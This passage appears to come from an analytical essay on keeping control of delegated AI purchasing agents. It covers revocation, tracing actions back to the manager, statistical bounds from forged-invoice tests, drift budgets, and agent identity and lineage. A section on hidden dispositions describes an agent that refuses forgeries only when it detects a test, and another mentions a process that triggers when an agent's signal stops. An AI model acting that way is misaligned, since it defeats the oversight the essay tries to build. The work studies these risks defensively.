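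The agents' own reports are poor evidence, so the manager reads the payment service's log. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, allow three results: proof that nothing more can happen under the old authority, evidence that something still can, and "indeterminate". If a supplier's system can't show whether it still holds an order, the result is indeterminate, however long she waits. She should still wait a while before reading the log, because stopping an agent can itself trigger new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent.

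A merged agent may need a more selective stop. If it also buys supplies for a neighbouring firm, the manager's command should end everything it does on her authority, but work the neighbour has independently authorised could continue.

### Tracing an action to the manager

For each of 20 logged actions, the manager tries to identify the agent that carried it out, then whoever gave that agent the job, and so on back to herself. She can complete this chain for 19 of them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the share of actions with a complete chain *attribution completeness* in *Auditable Agents*, and here it is 95%.

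The toner order is the exception, because the supplier's log identifies the server that sent it but nothing links that server to the helper, agent 2 or the manager. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this happening when a helper calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user.

*AgentCap* (2026) follows the chain in the same direction before it allows an action, and requires every link to be valid at that moment. If the manager revoked agent 2's authority this morning, the helper would fail the check this afternoon even if it passed yesterday.

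Few managers could examine every link in a long chain of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or halt and ask the person for new authority. An agent that owns nothing cannot realistically accept liability, so it would have to halt.

### Twenty-seven forged invoices

Before the month began, the agent refused all 27 forged invoices in a test. Afterwards the merged agent also refuses all 27, each in a fresh session. If its true rate of paying forgeries is p, the chance of a clean record in 27 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁷. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

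p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 0.105

So the merged agent might still pay about one forgery in ten. The same formula gives a limit of 13.9% for 20 clean trials, which matches the figure in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026). A common shortcut, 3/n, gives 11.1% for 27 trials, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. To reduce the limit to 1%, the manager would need 299 clean trials, the number Kaur (2026) also gives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

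The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If she had used nine invoices three times each, and the agent always treated the same invoice the same way, she would effectively have had nine trials and a limit of 28%. Chen's main experiment on compaction used nine tasks three times each, so GLM's clean record in it is weaker evidence than 27 independent trials would be. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) estimates that its 8,830 responses, all to the same 350 prompts, were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones.

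If the manager first confirms that the four copies have the same model, instructions and tools, 27 clean trials on each count as 108 clean trials of one configuration, and the limit falls to 2.7%. The helper has different instructions, so it needs its own test.

The manager shouldn't count on one copy to catch another's mistakes, because copies can share them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran pairs of agents on the same model, in 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap.

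### Someone has to choose the properties

An audit of this kind can't detect the loss of a property that nobody listed. Knight's old code once counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function and didn't retest the old code, which it no longer used. Seven years later, that code ran on the eighth server and didn't stop when an order was complete.

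Control doesn't require the same properties everywhere, so somebody has to choose which ones to list. The manager's list, for example, leaves out fairness to suppliers, which a supplier might put first. But a test of identity involves the same choice, since somebody has to decide whether a catchphrase counts, and an explicit list at least lets people argue about what is missing. This defends the method, but it doesn't show that any particular list is right.

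The manager should also make her list before the operation. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from that log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains.

### Small permitted changes add up

An agent can pass the check at every step and still fail overall, because small losses accumulate, as in the earlier example of ten rounds of copying. The manager therefore needs to compare the agent with a fixed starting point. The FDA has a similar requirement for medical devices in the United States. A manufacturer may make several changes without seeking new clearance, but each time it must compare the device with the version the FDA most recently cleared. According to AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, the manufacturer should also assess multiple changes both separately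 and together.

The manager can also treat the tolerance as a budget. In the framework that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, the tolerances of the agents and handovers in a chain add up at worst. Three agents with an allowance of 0.02 each, and two handovers with 0.01 each, could deviate by

3 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.08

If she can accept only 0.04 in total, she has to halve every allowance.

Together these measures answer the objection, as long as the baseline stays fixed. If she approves a new baseline every month, the agent can drift again from each one, so she should approve a new baseline as carefully as she would a new agent.

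### Hidden dispositions escape tests

An agent might refuse forged invoices when it detects a test and pay them otherwise. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Kaur argues that if an agent adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the tests together can reveal only that strategy.

Rare faults are hard to find even without deception. Suppose one agent pays a forgery once in 1,000 times and another once in 2,000. A clean record over 520 trials is 77% as likely from the worse agent as from the better one, so the record does little to distinguish them.

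Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones well are more useful than a larger number of weak tests. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that elicits bad behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. A safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to pass it, so a single pass is fairly strong evidence that a model is safe.

But an agent that conceals its tendencies well enough could pass that too, so the objection defeats any claim that tests have proved a disposition survived. The manager's best reply is to rely on limits that work whatever the agent is inclined to do. If the payment service and ledger work properly, a secretly dishonest agent with $90 can lose no more than $90.

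### An unrelated replacement could pass

Suppose another company's agent, with no connection to the old one, passes all five checks. It will pass even the trace if the manager authorised it herself. By definition, no property was conserved, because the new agent's properties didn't come from the old one, but that gives the manager no reason to worry.

The best reply is to accept the result. As far as the five properties go, the manager has as much control as before and doesn't need the agent to be the same one, just as a firm that hires a new accountant doesn't need her to be the old one.

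Descent is still evidence of how an agent will behave. The old agent worked for months, and a copy with the same weights and instructions probably shares its habits, good and bad, including many that nobody tested. The manager knows much less about the newcomer, so she should test it more thoroughly before giving it the same budget.

### Past wrongdoing

Suppose the original agent paid a forged invoice in March and its developer then corrected the fault. Its successor now refuses every forged invoice, and so does another agent that never paid one. Testing how the two behave now cannot show which one descends from the agent that paid. The successor may not even have a record of the payment, much as the old general in Reid's example had forgotten being flogged as a boy.

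Philosophers disagree about whether a person can stop being blameworthy. Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, compares being blameworthy to being a good dancer, which a person can stop being. On this view, a thief who apologises, compensates the victim and reforms can become less blameworthy, though she still stole. Clarke, in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, replies that guilt for a particular act, such as a theft, can never lapse.

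On either view, blaming someone for a theft depends on a fact about the past. Khoury and Matheson (2018), in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, argue that being the same person isn't enough to remain blameworthy. The history is still relevant, though, so present behaviour isn't all that matters. These philosophers are discussing people, and an AI agent may not be blameworthy at all, but its owner may still owe somebody money for what it did.

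A more useful reply is to also conserve the record of past acts. This works for most practical purposes, but the record is only evidence of those acts. If somebody deletes it, an audit may reveal that it is missing but can't recover what the agent did.

### Questions that need lineage or identity

"Which process sent the toner order?" is a question about numerical identity. Several agents used the same model and could place orders, but only one process sent this order. Permission records can't identify it because they show only who was allowed to act. *SARC* (2026) calls for every log entry to identify the person at the start of the chain, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority and the rules that the system checked. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) asks, among other things, which instances acted under a given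 delegation and which actions helpers performed. An investigator could answer both questions if the records distinguished instances from delegations.

Other questions require only lineage. If the manager discovers that someone tampered with agent 2 before it split, she must find every agent descended from it, whether or not they count as the same agent. She also needs lineage to know which promises to suppliers the merged agent has taken over, and whether two agents that vouch for an invoice reached their views separately or inherited the same note.
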